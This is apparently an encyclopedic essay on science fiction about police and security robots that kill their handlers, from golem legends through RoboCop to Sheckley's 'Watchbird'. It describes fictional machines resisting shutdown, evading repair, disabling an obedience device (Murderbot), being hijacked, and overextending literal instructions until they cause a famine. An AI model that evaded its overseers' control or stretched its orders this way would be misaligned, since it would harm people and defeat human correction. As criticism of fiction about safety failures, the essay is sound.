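# Police Robots That Turn on Their Officers, and the Rogue Machine in Science Fiction

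## What these stories are and where they came from

Police robots that kill the people in charge of them have recurred in science fiction since the 1950s, first in magazine stories and later in comics, films, television series and games. *Chopping Mall*, a low-budget American film of 1986, is a simple example. A mall buys three robots to guard its shops at night. Lightning damages the computer that controls them, and the robots kill the technicians on duty, then go after the teenagers who have stayed past closing time.

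A police robot is a machine that can use force and is built to enforce the law or guard people or property. Private security robots like those in *Chopping Mall* count, because the fiction hardly separates them from public ones. In *RoboCop* (1987), for example, a single company runs the Detroit police and builds the robots. A handler is any human responsible for the machine, whether the officer it works with, the technician who runs it or the owner who commands it. A rogue machine is one that harms people its handlers did not want harmed, whatever the cause. Quite often there is no malice involved. The mall robots, for example, go rogue only because their computer is damaged.

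Most of these machines are also autonomous, meaning they can choose and carry out an action without a human directing each step. If a remote-controlled robot kills an officer, the operator is the killer, and the story is an ordinary murder story.

The word "robocop" was in use well before the film *RoboCop*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction dates it to 1957 and defines it as "a robotic or bionic law enforcement officer". Smithsonian Magazine traces that use to a Harlan Ellison short story in which a robocop with tentacles pursues one of the characters. The word "bionic" means the definition also covers the film's hero, a murdered policeman whom a company rebuilds as part machine. He keeps a human mind, but he belongs with the other police robots because the company also gives him directives, built-in rules that he cannot choose to ignore.

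### Why a police robot is a special case

A police robot hurts people as part of its job, so its designers cannot simply forbid harm. They have to specify whom it may harm, when, and on whose orders, and the design can fail on any of these conditions. For the first few seconds, a wrongful shooting by a police robot also looks much like a justified one to onlookers. When a robot cook stabs someone, by contrast, everybody in the story knows at once that something has gone wrong, because nothing in a cook's work calls for stabbing people.

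The builders make the machine obedient to keep its weapons under control, but an obedient machine will use those weapons for whoever gives the order. If the machine goes wrong, its handlers need an override, meaning any way for a human to stop or countermand it, and the machine is probably better armed than they are.

In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), the police robots have no override, by design. The alien visitor Klaatu explains at the end that his civilisation has handed its policing to robots like his companion Gort, and that nobody can take the power back. *Promise of Science*, a web guide to the genre from Science Fiction Filmsite, correctly classes Gort as robot police but wrongly describes him as incapable of physical violence; he vaporises two soldiers. The film presents the arrangement as a success, though a viewer may well find it more alarming than the malfunction in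 *Chopping Mall*.

In George Lucas's *THX 1138* (1971), the people of an underground city must take drugs, and obedient robots with chrome faces and police uniforms keep order. Science Fiction Filmsite notes that there are hundreds of these robots, all alike in looks and behaviour, with a very limited range and no sign of thinking for themselves. They are also clumsy, and people trying to escape get past them easily. When the hero runs, the robots chase him until the pursuit goes over budget, then stop when the authorities call it off. They never turn on a handler, and all the harm they do is harm that the city's rulers want done, so by the definition above they are not rogue machines. The film shows that robots can be under their handlers' control and still be unsafe to live with, whereas the other stories tend to treat control and safety as the same thing.

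### Who gets killed

The victim is seldom an actual police officer. In *RoboCop*, an enforcement robot shoots a junior executive of the company that made it. The robots in *Chopping Mall* kill technicians, who are also employees, and then bystanders. The police prototype in *R.O.T.O.R.* (1987), a low-budget imitation of *RoboCop* and *The Terminator*, kills a motorist over a traffic offence. In the *X-Men* comics of 1965, robots called Sentinels turn on the scientist who invented them.

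In a minority of rogue-machine stories, the machine attacks the forces of order. The mechanical hound in Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451* (1953) belongs to a brigade of firemen who burn books and in effect police reading, and it ends up hunting one of the firemen. In the second season of *Andor* (2025), a television series set in the *Star Wars* universe, rebels reprogram one of the Empire's security droids, and it kills the Empire's own security troops. The victim is usually someone who built the machine, sold it or attended its demonstration, which puts the blame on engineers or executives. Few of these stories explore in much depth what it would be like for an officer to patrol with such a machine.

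### Forerunners

Artificial guards are far older than the word "robot". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry mentions automated guards in Greek literature, both dogs and giants. The gold and silver dogs at the palace of Alcinous in the *Odyssey* fit this description, as does Talos, the bronze giant who patrols Crete.

The golem of Jewish legend comes closer to a policeman. In the Prague version, according to the *Golem* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Rabbi Judah Loew makes a man called Joseph from the sand and mud of the river Vltava, brings him to life by ritual, and uses him to inspect the streets of the ghetto. The golem is explicitly a human instrument with no inclination to good or evil, so he has no motive to betray anyone or to refuse an order.

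The handler's death comes from a different golem legend, about Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm in Poland. Christoph Arnold, a Christian writer, recorded it in a letter of 1674. The rabbi makes a servant of clay with the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. Erasing the first letter changes the word to "dead" and stops the golem. But the golem keeps growing until the rabbi can no longer reach the letter. He orders it to take off its boots and erases the letter when it bends down, but the clay falls on him and crushes him. The rabbi dies even though the golem obeys him and the override works as designed.

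Historians generally regard the legend of the golem of Prague as a literary invention of the early nineteenth century, and the first known versions appeared in print in the 1830s, after Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). Clarke (1993), *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, an article for engineers by an information-technology consultant, treats the Prague golem as an important precursor of the novel, but only the Chelm story is old enough to be one.

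*Frankenstein* gave the creature a grievance, which the golem lacked. In common speech, a Frankenstein monster is a creation that turns on its irresponsible creator, though people mostly remember the killing and not the neglect that led to it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Frankenstein Monster* entry notes that Shelley's creature begins as a gentle soul and gradually becomes monstrous because his maker and everyone else react to him with horror.

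The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's Czech play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers rise up and destroy humanity. He took it from *robota*, compulsory labour, so obedience was part of the meaning from the start. The Internet Archive (2021) reported that the word appears in an English subtitle on the title page of the play's 1920 first edition, three years earlier than the previous dating. Clarke gives 1918, for a short story by Čapek, but anyone can check the title page.

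American pulp magazines, which were cheap fiction monthlies, soon had menacing robots too. The machine in Abner J. Gelula's "Automaton" (1931) has designs on its creator's daughter and has to be destroyed. The robot in Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934) conquers the world and is about to remake humans to be like robots when his regime falls.

### Asimov's objection and his Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories in 1940, said he was tired of the one plot he found in the magazines, in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". His own robots would be, in a phrase that Clarke quotes, "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". He reasoned that people put hilts on knives and banisters on stairs, so the makers of robots would also build in safety features.

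Asimov's complaint is shaky as history. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it "a trifle disingenuous", because sympathetic robots had appeared before his, including the hero of Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (January 1939). It also finds that the balance had shifted towards sympathetic robots by the later 1930s. Asimov's description fits the magazines of 1931 better than those of 1940, and it fits the 1950s better still. The encyclopedia links a new suspicion of technology in that decade to the atom bomb, and lists many stories from the period in which robots kill people or try to, including Asimov's own novel *The Naked Sun* (1956). Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird", an early story about machines built for law enforcement, belongs to this second wave.

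Asimov's safety feature was a set of three rules, which he imagined as physically built into every robot brain. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* entry, the First Law appeared alone in "Liar!" in 1941, and all three appeared in "Runaround" in 1942. Asimov credited the wording to his editor, John W. Campbell, who thought the laws were already implicit in the stories.

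The ranking matters most for police robots because obedience comes second. Clarke concludes that nobody can use such a robot as a tool or accomplice in battery or murder, since the First Law overrides the order. The version in "Liar!", quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Isaac Asimov* quotations, explicitly rules out injury even when it is "directly ordered by another human".

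A robot bound by Asimov's First Law could not do the part of police work that involves force. It could not shoot a gunman, and it could hardly stand by while an officer shot him. Anyone who writes about an armed police robot therefore has to drop the law or add an exception, and the choice of exception tends to decide the plot. In Terry Pratchett's comic fantasy *Going Postal* (2004), a swindler protests that a golem may not harm a human being, and the golem adds, "Unless Ordered To Do So By Duly Constituted Authority". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this variant highly plausible. It reverses Asimov's ranking by putting obedience to the right person above not doing harm, so whether the robot may hurt someone depends on who counts as the right person.

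Asimov called the fear he was writing against the "Frankenstein complex". The term first appears in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where a character admits that the complex has some justification and gives it as the reason for having a First Law. In a 1954 article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Asimov explained that people may know perfectly well that the Three Laws exist and still feel "an ineradicable fear and distrust for robots on an emotional level". The term therefore describes a fear that persists after engineers have dealt with the danger, and it implies that they have. "Little Lost Robot" is an odd place to introduce this idea, because its robots have a First Law without the part about failing to act, and the people around them have good reason to worry. Police-robot stories start from much the same position, because there too someone has weakened the safeguard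 for the sake of the job.

### The works in order of date

The list keeps to stories in which a machine polices or guards people, with a few borderline cases.

- 1951, *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (film): an alien civilisation polices itself with robots that it cannot call off.
- 1953, "Watchbird" (short story, Robert Sheckley): flying machines that prevent murder keep widening their idea of what murder is.
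- 1953, *Fahrenheit 451* (novel, Ray Bradbury): the firemen's mechanical hound hunts a fireman.
- 1965, *The X-Men*, from no. 14 (comic, Stan Lee and Jack Kirby): robots built to guard humanity against mutants turn on their inventor.
- 1970, "Brillo" (short story, Ben Bova and Harlan Ellison): a robot patrolman with a human partner applies the law without discretion.
- 1971, *THX 1138* (film): identical robot police obey a tyrannical city.
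- 1984, *Runaway* (film): a policeman tracks robots that a criminal scientist has altered to kill.
- 1986, *Chopping Mall* (film): lightning turns three security robots into killers.
- 1987, *RoboCop* (film): the enforcement robot ED-209 shoots an executive at its own demonstration.
- 1987, *R.O.T.O.R.* (film): an unfinished police robot gets out of the laboratory.
- 1992, "Mechanismo" (comic strip in the *Judge Dredd* series): a trial of robot judges on the streets goes wrong.
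- 2004, *I, Robot* (film): a central computer uses household robots to put a city under curfew.
- 2015, *Chappie* (film): an engineer sabotages Johannesburg's robot police to promote his own machine.
- 2018, *Detroit: Become Human* (game): the player decides whether a police android stays loyal.
- 2025, *Andor*, second season (television series): rebels reprogram an imperial security droid.
- 2025, *Murderbot* (television series, from the books by Martha Wells): a company's security robot has secretly disabled the device that makes it obey.
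- 2026, *Mercy* (film): a detective stands trial before an artificial judge with the power to execute him, a system that he himself had championed.

### Four accounts of why the machine turns

These stories explain the killing in four ways. In the first, a fault in the machine's parts or program makes it use force that nobody ordered. In the second, the machine carries out an order exactly as stated, although the person giving the order meant something narrower or different. In the third, a criminal, a rebel or a hidden superior has taken control of the machine while its handlers believe they still command it. In the fourth, the machine revolts, which requires machine agency, a capacity to act on aims of its own.

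One work can support more than one of these accounts, and its characters sometimes disagree about which one applies. In *Fahrenheit 451*, the hound growls at the fireman Montag, who suspects that somebody has tampered with its memory to set it against him. His captain answers that the hound has no likes or dislikes and simply functions, and that the technicians will check it in the morning.

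## The machine breaks

The fire captain in *Fahrenheit 451* treats the hound's growling as a fault for the technicians to fix. In many police-robot stories, the robot attacks because of such a fault, and nobody, human or robot, wants the victim dead.

Audiences readily accept a malfunction because they have seen cars and printers fail. A revolt needs a motive and a hijacking needs a villain, but a malfunction needs only a fault and people who arm the robot in too much of a hurry to check for one. A malfunction also fits the pattern of victims, since these robots mostly kill whoever is nearest, often someone they have never encountered before. A robot with a grudge would presumably be more selective.

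### The boardroom scene in *RoboCop*

The best-known malfunction in the genre comes about twelve minutes into *RoboCop*. Omni Consumer Products (OCP), the company that runs the Detroit police, plans to replace the old city with a development called Delta City. OCP's second-in-command, Dick Jones, tells the board that the project needs a policeman who never eats or sleeps. He brings in ED-209, a two-legged "Enforcement Droid" seven feet tall, with guns for hands. According to Filmsite's *RoboCop (1987)*, Jones promotes it as a self-sufficient robot and the hot military product of the next decade.

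Jones demonstrates an arrest by picking a junior executive called Kinney from the audience and telling him to point a pistol at the robot. ED-209 behaves correctly at first. "Please put down your weapon," it says. "You have 20 seconds to comply." Kinney drops the pistol, which should end the demonstration.

The robot steps forward, growls, and tells Kinney that he now has fifteen seconds. His hands are already empty, so he can do nothing more to comply. He tries to get in among his colleagues, who push him away because the guns are pointed at him. The technicians at the control panel cannot shut the robot down in time. ED-209 cites a section of the penal code, counts down the last seconds, announces that it is authorised to use physical force, and fires burst after burst. Kinney falls backwards onto the scale model of Delta City.

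Bob Morton, another ambitious executive, shouts for somebody to call a paramedic. The chairman, known as the Old Man, tells Jones that he is very disappointed. Jones says he is sure it is only a glitch, "a temporary setback". The Old Man is appalled at the word "glitch", but then complains about money. He says construction begins in six months and a delay could cost fifty million dollars in interest. Morton then pitches his own project, which becomes RoboCop.

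The film never identifies the fault. MovieMaker assumes that ED-209 does not see Kinney drop the gun, which is the most natural reading. The robot might instead see the gun fall but have no rule for treating that as surrender, or it might be unable to cancel a countdown once it has started. In each case, everything after the first error works as it should. The robot warns Kinney, cites the law, counts accurately and fires when the time is up. The countdown is the best evidence in the scene that Kinney's death is an accident, because a machine that wanted him dead would not need one.

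The growl is harder to explain as a mere fault, because it sounds like temper. The film-makers added it deliberately. New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *The 1987 RoboCop‘s ED-209* reports that the sound is a panther's, and its critic thinks the robot seems angry with people for making it chase them. One of the robot's animators, in vfxblog's *Randal M. Dutra on ‘RoboCop’ and the stop-motion ED-209* (2017), calls it "an overgrown bully" with a very low, unimaginative artificial intelligence.

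Later in the film, ED-209 chases RoboCop to a staircase, tries the first step with its toes, falls, and lies at the bottom kicking. Phil Tippett, who led the animation, told Magid (1988), in *Tried-and-True Style for RoboCop*, that the director had asked for something like a mad bee or a baby. None of this means ED-209 has aims of its own. A manufacturer could well add a growl to frighten suspects, and Dutra's own explanation of the staircase scene is that nobody had programmed the robot for stairs. Viewers still see a tantrum, because they read anger into a malfunction if the machine makes the right noises. A frightened character's claim that the robot "hates" someone is therefore poor evidence of a revolt.

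### The safeguards that were missing

Dutra describes the dark joke behind ED-209 as "lethal ability with no failsafe". A fail-safe is an arrangement that makes a system harmless when part of it goes wrong, as a lift's brakes grip the rails if the cable snaps. ED-209 does the reverse, because the error leaves it on course to shoot. OCP had also left out several other protections, any one of which would probably have saved Kinney:

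- The guns held live ammunition, although blanks would have shown the board exactly the same procedure.
- The robot did not check again whether the suspect was armed before it fired.
- When the countdown ran out, the default was to shoot. It could have been to hold position and call an officer.
- No human had to approve the shot. ED-209 announces its own authorisation.
- The technicians had no override that worked within fifteen seconds.
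- There was no barrier between the robot and the people watching it.
- As far as the film shows, nobody had rehearsed the demonstration with a dummy in Kinney's place.

The pistol is a separate hazard, because Kinney waves it about in a crowded room. The fan wiki TV Tropes questions why anyone would give him a loaded gun, and notes that it is still loaded and in an unlocked case when Jones grabs it at the end of the film. The wiki lists all this under artistic licence and calls the board stupid. That is fair on gun safety, but ED-209 is also there to be sold. Tippett told Magid that the robot was "a piece of junk designed to kill people" which nevertheless had to look attractive to customers, so the designers gave it sleek lines along with the grey paint and warning stickers of a prototype. A salesman who wants the board to feel the product's power has a reason, though a bad one, to load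 the pistol.

So the fault could kill Kinney only because of bad decisions that OCP's staff had made before he picked up the pistol.

### What the writer and the director said

Edward Neumeier, who wrote the film with Michael Miner, had worked as a junior executive at Universal Pictures. In Vice's *Technology Issue Extra How Not to Afford a Flying Car*, an interview from about 2009, he says that most of the boardroom material came from that period. During meetings he used to daydream that a giant robot would burst into the room and start gunning people down. The script added the demonstration and the malfunction, which give the shooting causes, and the people at the table are responsible for most of them.

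ED-209 also had its guns from the beginning. VFX Voice traces the robot to a Japanese model kit that Neumeier had seen, which had enormous guns for arms. The police work came later and suits the design poorly, because a robot with guns for arms can threaten or shoot a suspect but can't handcuff him.

Neumeier also gave the scene a political meaning. According to New Times Broward-Palm Beach, he says on a DVD commentary that ED-209 stands for the American strategy of "urban pacification" in Vietnam, brought home to an American city. The technician who switches the robot on, Dr McNamara, is named after the defence secretary of the Vietnam years. On this reading, the trouble starts well before the robot malfunctions, when a company sends a weapon designed for war to make arrests.

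He comes closest to the accident account in a passing remark to Vice. He had read that American military researchers worried about robots turning and firing on friendly positions, and he supposed the next generation would have to worry about "robots not understanding who to kill in the fog of war". Kinney faces the same problem, since the robot has mistaken him for an armed man.

The director, Paul Verhoeven, cared most about how long the shooting went on. According to Melon Farmers' *BBFC Cuts RoboCop*, a history of the film's censorship, he filmed the death three times before there was enough blood to satisfy him. The American ratings board objected, and he had to remove about five seconds. Verhoeven thought this ruined the joke. He said the idea of a machine "shooting well beyond reason" was close to Chaplin, and audiences who had laughed at the full version did not laugh at the cut one.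 Purple Revolver's *RoboCop review RoboCop 1987* reports that he also intended the call for a paramedic as black comedy.

The joke works only if the killing is an accident. A man who kept firing into a body for that long would seem full of hatred, but ED-209 seems stuck, because its program has not registered that Kinney is dead. Not everybody finds this funny. In The Dissolve's *RoboCop forum*, one critic calls Kinney's death scary and lists it among the moments that keep the film's violence "real and ugly".

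The franchise later repeated the scene with a different victim. In the game *RoboCop: Rogue City* (2023), according to the RoboCop Wiki, a malfunctioning ED-209 kills a police officer in much the same way. This is one of the few versions in which the robot shoots the kind of person it would have to work beside.

### Other robots that break

*R.O.T.O.R.* came out in the same year as *RoboCop* and is a much worse film, but it shows the rush to deploy a police robot more clearly. Its hero, Barrett Coldyron, runs a police laboratory in Dallas that is developing a robot patrolman. His superior wants the robot finished within weeks to please a senator. Coldyron says it needs years, and he loses his job over the argument. Then an accident in the laboratory switches the prototype on. It rides out on patrol, stops a couple for speeding, kills the man, and spends much of the film hunting the woman.

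Strictly speaking, this robot is unfinished rather than broken. It can ride a motorcycle, recognise an offence and use a gun, but it lacks whatever would have stopped it from killing someone for speeding. That was presumably one of the things Coldyron wanted the years to work on. An unfinished police robot is more dangerous than most other unfinished robots, because engineers tend to get a machine moving before they teach it restraint, and if somebody cuts the project short, the restraint is left out.

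In the Hong Kong action film *Gen-Y Cops* (2000), another demonstration fails when an American-built robot shoots people during a test. The film spends little time on the cause and soon moves on to the criminals who want the robot. The malfunction mainly shows the audience what kind of weapon the criminals would be getting.

The malfunction in *Chopping Mall* is the most purely accidental of the group, since the robots work as advertised until lightning strikes. The technicians die first because they are closest, and a janitor dies soon after. The robots still wish people a nice day. As with ED-209's countdown, this politeness suggests that most of the program is intact and that the damage affects only the part that distinguishes customers and staff from intruders.

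The mall's designers planned for burglars and confused employees, but not for robots that malfunction. Staff carry badges that should make the robots leave them alone, and steel doors seal the building at night to keep thieves out. When the robots malfunction, people who should run trust their badges instead, and the doors lock the victims in with the robots until morning. The only reliable way to stop the robots is to disable the main computer, but people have to cross the part of the building that the robots patrol to reach it.

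"Mechanismo", which ran in *Judge Dredd Megazine* in 1992 and 1993, is about a police force whose robots malfunction. It is set in Mega-City One, a vast future city whose judges arrest, sentence and sometimes execute offenders on the spot. A series of catastrophes has left the city short of judges, and Chief Judge McGruder backs a trial of robots to fill the gap. Joe Dredd, the most experienced judge on the streets, opposes the trial from the start. On patrol, the robots begin killing people over minor offences, and Dredd has to hunt them down. One of them, Number Five, escapes and carries on enforcing the law by itself.

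McGruder has a better excuse than Jones or the mall's managers, because her city does need more police. But the fault is hard to spot in Mega-City One, where human judges hand out savage sentences for trivial crimes every day. A robot has to be much harsher than they are before anybody can be sure it is malfunctioning.

### A fault the engineers cannot explain

In all these stories, somebody could in principle find the defect and repair it. Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) removes that possibility. It is set in a holiday resort where guests pay to fight and seduce lifelike androids in imitations of the Old West, medieval Europe and ancient Rome. The androids are not police robots, but they carry weapons, and handlers in a control room have the sole job of keeping the guests safe.

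The androids start to break down more often than the staff expect. The breakdowns appear in one part of the resort and then in the next, and the chief supervisor tells his colleagues that the pattern resembles an infectious disease. They doubt that machines can infect one another. He replies that other computers designed some of the androids, and that the staff do not know exactly how they work. Audiences in 1973 had little experience of faults that spread between machines. Computer viruses became common only in the following decade, and they have made the supervisor's comparison seem much more sensible.

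The resort stays open while the staff discuss all this. A mechanical rattlesnake bites a guest, an android servant refuses another guest's advances, and a robot knight kills a third in a sword fight. The technicians then use their override and cut the power, but the androids keep going on stored energy. The control-room doors will not open without electricity, and the technicians suffocate inside.

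*Westworld* illustrates why working through a list of missing safeguards, like the one for ED-209, may not prevent accidents. The resort's pistols have body-heat sensors that are supposed to stop them firing at a living person, yet a robot gunslinger shoots a guest dead. An extra safeguard helps only if it can keep working when the rest of the system fails. The resort's sensors, androids and doors all belong to one system, and they fail together.

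The film also shows how hard it can be to tell a fault from a revolt. To the technicians in the control room, the servant who refuses a guest looks like another breakdown, but she might be refusing as a woman would, and they cannot tell which. Crichton never explains the failures. An accident is the simpler reading, because they begin with minor breakdowns and show no sign of a plan, but that pattern is the only evidence for it.

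### Why the machine had a gun

The obvious weakness of the accident account is that it leaves out the decisions people made before the machine broke. A fault explains why ED-209 fired at Kinney, but not why its guns were loaded or why a company was offering such a machine to a city. Lightning explains why the robots in *Chopping Mall* mistake teenagers for intruders, but somebody had already decided that a shopping centre guard needed a laser strong enough to blow a person's head apart.

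The account also suits the manufacturer. "Only a glitch" is Jones's own defence, and it implies that the company can fix the fault and carry on selling. MovieMaker calls the boardroom scene perhaps the most persuasive argument against artificial intelligence in policing. That argument would be rather weak if the dropped pistol were the whole problem, since OCP could solve it with a better camera and a working switch.

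Defenders of these stories can reply that the malfunction only draws the audience in, and that the real target is the decision to deploy the machine. The evidence for this is strong in *RoboCop*, where Jones later complains that ED-209 was a guaranteed military sale and asks who cares whether it works. Kali Wallace, writing about *RoboCop* in Reactor (2026), observes that nobody in the boardroom cares about crime either; they want the city empty so they can build on it. An essay from Criterion makes the related point that big business in the film profits once from creating the mess and again from the machine it makes to deal with it.

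The plot supports them. OCP never announces that it has found the fault, yet by the end of the film an ED-209 is guarding the front entrance of the company's tower, and Jones is urging the board to put more of them all over the city. The company can build a safeguard when it wants one, since it gives RoboCop a secret fourth directive that protects its senior executives from arrest.

In the 2014 remake of *RoboCop*, the ED-209s no longer malfunction. They patrol Tehran under American occupation, and in the opening scenes one orders a boy with a kitchen knife to drop it, then shoots him. The critic in New Times Broward-Palm Beach complains that the robots "appear to function perfectly as intended, and where's the fun in that?" He is probably right that this is less funny. But since no part has failed, a viewer who dislikes the shooting has to object to the patrol itself, an objection the original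 film only hints at.

The reply fits some of the other works better than others. *R.O.T.O.R.* plainly blames the superior who sets the deadline, and *Westworld* blames managers who keep a resort open while its machines fail. *Chopping Mall* hardly seems to blame anyone. Lightning causes its accident, and the film says almost nothing about the people who bought the lasers, though a viewer may ask about them.

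A broader sense of "accident" covers most of this. Plane crash investigators who find a cracked bolt also ask who inspected it, how much time the inspector had, and who set the schedule. By that standard Kinney's death is still an accident, because nobody at OCP wanted him dead, and Jones's sales plan is one of its causes along with the faulty sensor or timer. This account is better than the one Jones offers, but it does not fit completely. Someone who does not care whether a weapon works and then points it at a colleague is reckless, and a court would probably treat that differently from bad luck.

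In the later episodes of "Mechanismo", the Justice Department builds a second generation of robot judges to correct the failings of the first. Dredd still wants the programme stopped, so he illegally destroys one of the new machines and conceals what he has done. His opposition to the improved robots suggests that he objects to more than the faults of the first ones.

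## The machine obeys its orders too literally

A police robot that works perfectly can still attack the wrong person if its instructions are wrong. This is literal obedience, which means following an order exactly as worded, whatever the person giving it meant. The robots in these stories obey this way because nobody has given them any other guidance.

One way to tell literal obedience from a malfunction is to imagine replacing the machine with another of the same model. If ED-209 shot Kinney because of a bad sensor, another ED-209 with a good sensor would have let him live. If the instruction was at fault, the replacement would have done the same thing.

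The clearest example is Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953), in which the American government orders a fleet of flying machines to prevent murder. Scientists have found that most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions just before they kill. The first detectors stood in police stations, but officers could not reach the crime in time, so the manufacturers put the detector inside a metal bird. Each bird patrols without direction from a control room, knocks attackers down with an electric shock, and transmits whatever it learns to all the others.

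Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, dislikes the circuits that let the birds learn. He thinks there may be a moral danger in leaving such decisions to a machine, but he cannot say what the danger is. He has testified that without these circuits the birds would stop only about seventy per cent of murders. The government's representative replies that it would be unfair to let innocent people die for the sake of a philosophical scruple, and Gelsen unhappily agrees.

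### The five conditions

Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, tells him what the circuits contain. In paraphrase, there are five conditions:

1. The watchbird's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes.
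4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. The watchbird can detect these calmer murderers from information that fits the definition of murder.

Macintyre considers this foolproof. But in English and American law, murder is roughly the unlawful killing of a human being by someone who means to kill or do serious harm. The engineers' definition doesn't require that the killing be unlawful, that the victim be human, or that the killer intend harm. They presumably didn't notice these omissions because people assume all three conditions without thinking when they hear the word "murder".

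### From the robber to the fisherman

The first person a watchbird stops is a thief called Dinelli, who is pointing a gun at a grocer. When the grocer walks towards him, Dinelli panics and is about to fire. The watchbird detects the expected changes in his brain waves and glands and gives him a shock that throws him on his back. The bullet hits a display of breakfast food. The bird has done what its makers wanted, and it sends what it has learned about murder to the rest of the network.

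Greco, a hired killer, is harder to detect because he feels little while he waits for his target and shows none of the usual signs. A watchbird applies the two conditions about calm murderers, uses information from the whole network to work out that he is about to kill, and knocks him down with a shock. He gets up and aims again. The second shock leaves him on the ground, still trying to aim, and the third kills him. The target walks to his car without noticing.

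The makers would probably count Greco as a success too, but by this point the birds no longer need a murderer's brain waves, because they can compare what a person is doing with the definition. That requirement had kept them away from most people who kill for ordinary reasons. A butcher at work presumably doesn't have a murderer's glands, but he meets the definition because he stops the functions of living organisms.

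Violent crime has halved twice when Macintyre comes in, looking embarrassed, to report that a watchbird has knocked out a man in a slaughterhouse. The definition of murder covers the killing of any living organism, including cattle. Gelsen suggests that the meat packers mechanise their slaughtering, since the definition only counts killing by a living organism as murder. He thinks the circuits may need to be a little more discriminating, and goes back to his paperwork.

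In a prison, guards have strapped a condemned man into the electric chair when a watchbird flies in. The warden reaches for the switch and the bird knocks him down. A guard tries next and is knocked down too. Another guard shouts that this isn't murder and draws his gun, and the bird smashes him against the wall. He is right about the law, but the bird's definition of murder has no exception for court-ordered killings. The machine was built to stop deliberate killings, and by doing so here it has attacked officers of the state who were carrying out their duties. Some readers will take the bird's side, as the reviewer at SFF Remembrance does. The reviewer assumes that Sheckley opposed the death penalty, but admits that the story leaves this unclear.

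The farmer, Ollister, is whipping a horse that will not pull his wagon. Nobody is about to die, but the definition includes maltreatment, so a watchbird knocks him out of his seat. A fisherman then telephones Gelsen, who has already lost count of the complaints, to say that his family is starving because the birds will not let him fish. The birds protect fish because they are living organisms too. The family's hunger makes no difference, because the definition covers acts of violence, and keeping a man from fishing is not one.

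The network makes this worse. If a human constable arrested a butcher for murder, his sergeant would correct him and the mistake would go no further. But when one watchbird classes an ox as a murder victim, thousands of others receive the same information, with no sergeant to correct them, and use it to extend the definition of murder further.

### The thermometer

Before the watchbirds go wrong, Gelsen admits to Macintyre that they frighten him. Macintyre guesses that Gelsen is afraid they will wake up and decide to rule the world. Macintyre says a watchbird is no more dangerous than a car, an IBM calculator or a thermometer. It has no consciousness or will, and only responds to certain stimuli with certain operations. He thinks its lack of feeling is the best thing about it, because nobody can bribe or drug it.

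Macintyre is right about the machine. Sheckley later confirms that the watchbirds have no consciousness, hope or fear of failure, and they never revolt. That doesn't make them safe. Unlike a thermometer, a watchbird acts on what it measures and can change the standard it measures by. A car is a better comparison, because cars have no intentions either and still kill a great many people.

After complaints pile up, Macintyre works out what happened. Everybody had assumed that the birds would think as people do, and the engineers should have qualified the conditions. He says they only need to tell the birds that some things that look like murder are not. Gelsen replies that to do this properly they would have to know "just why and what murder is", and that if they knew that, they would not need the watchbirds.

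The last part of Macintyre's reply is wrong, because the government bought the watchbirds after the police kept arriving too late, and a perfect definition of murder would not have got an officer to the grocer's shop any sooner. The rest is more serious, because he has been treating the meaning of murder as a detail he can fill in later.

### The repair room and the Hawk

Washington orders a temporary shutdown. Technicians can turn a watchbird off only when it returns to its factory for weekly repairs. This works for a short time, and one company shuts down about a quarter of its birds.

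The remaining birds add this information to the rest and begin to count themselves as living organisms. The definition of murder forbids stopping the functions of a living organism, but the engineers never specified what a living organism is, and a watchbird does many of the things that living organisms do. When the senior control engineer at Gelsen's plant tries to turn one off, it knocks him unconscious. Gelsen protests that the birds have no sense of self-preservation. He is probably right, since they protect themselves for the same reason they protect fish. They still have a built-in order to return for repairs, but they stay away because the order to prevent murder is stronger.

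The birds keep expanding the definition. One stops a surgeon from making his first incision, and the patient dies. An old man trying to swat a fly with a newspaper gets a mild shock, and his heart fails. A driver cannot switch off his engine. The birds now class the Earth as a living organism, so farmers cannot plough, and parts of the country begin to starve.

The original instructions also allowed a watchbird to kill a murderer if all other means had failed, a provision that Macintyre left out of his summary. Under the expanded definition, murder has increased enormously since the birds began work, so they conclude that mild shocks have failed and start shocking to kill. Murder in the ordinary sense has also increased, because the birds are busy with cars and spiders. The police captain, who had cut his homicide squad to a skeleton crew, now has 50 percent more men than before.

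The manufacturers' solution is the Hawk, a faster and better armoured machine that hunts watchbirds. Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds wear out instead. That would take between six months and a year, and people are already dying of hunger, so the others have good reason to refuse. But in their hurry they build the Hawks without restricting circuits and give them better learning circuits than the watchbirds have.

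The Hawks destroy seventy-two watchbirds one day and only fifty the next, because the watchbirds are learning to take cover. Macintyre is confident that the daily count will rise again. Gelsen asks him what the Hawks will hunt once the watchbirds are gone, and advises him to start designing something to hunt the Hawks. At the end of the story, a Hawk that has been pursuing metal organisms discovers that it has to murder other kinds of living organism as well.

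The Hawk's instruction is the reverse of the watchbird's, but it depends on the same undefined term. Its makers have just seen that term cause a famine, yet they still don't define it. Such a stupid mistake is more believable than it may seem, because they have a week to carry out the orders of a president who will treat refusal as treason, and the Hawk does solve the only problem they have been asked about.

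### A patrolman without discretion

In "Brillo", a story by Ben Bova and Harlan Ellison published in *Analog* in August 1970, the robot's orders are the law itself. The title is a joke about metal fuzz, since Brillo is a brand of steel wool. The robot, Model X-44, has bright blue metal skin. According to the 2019 blog post *Brillo, Put Him Down*, it knows everything about the law but perhaps not enough about human beings. Mike Polchik, a veteran patrolman, has to take it on his beat for a night as a test.

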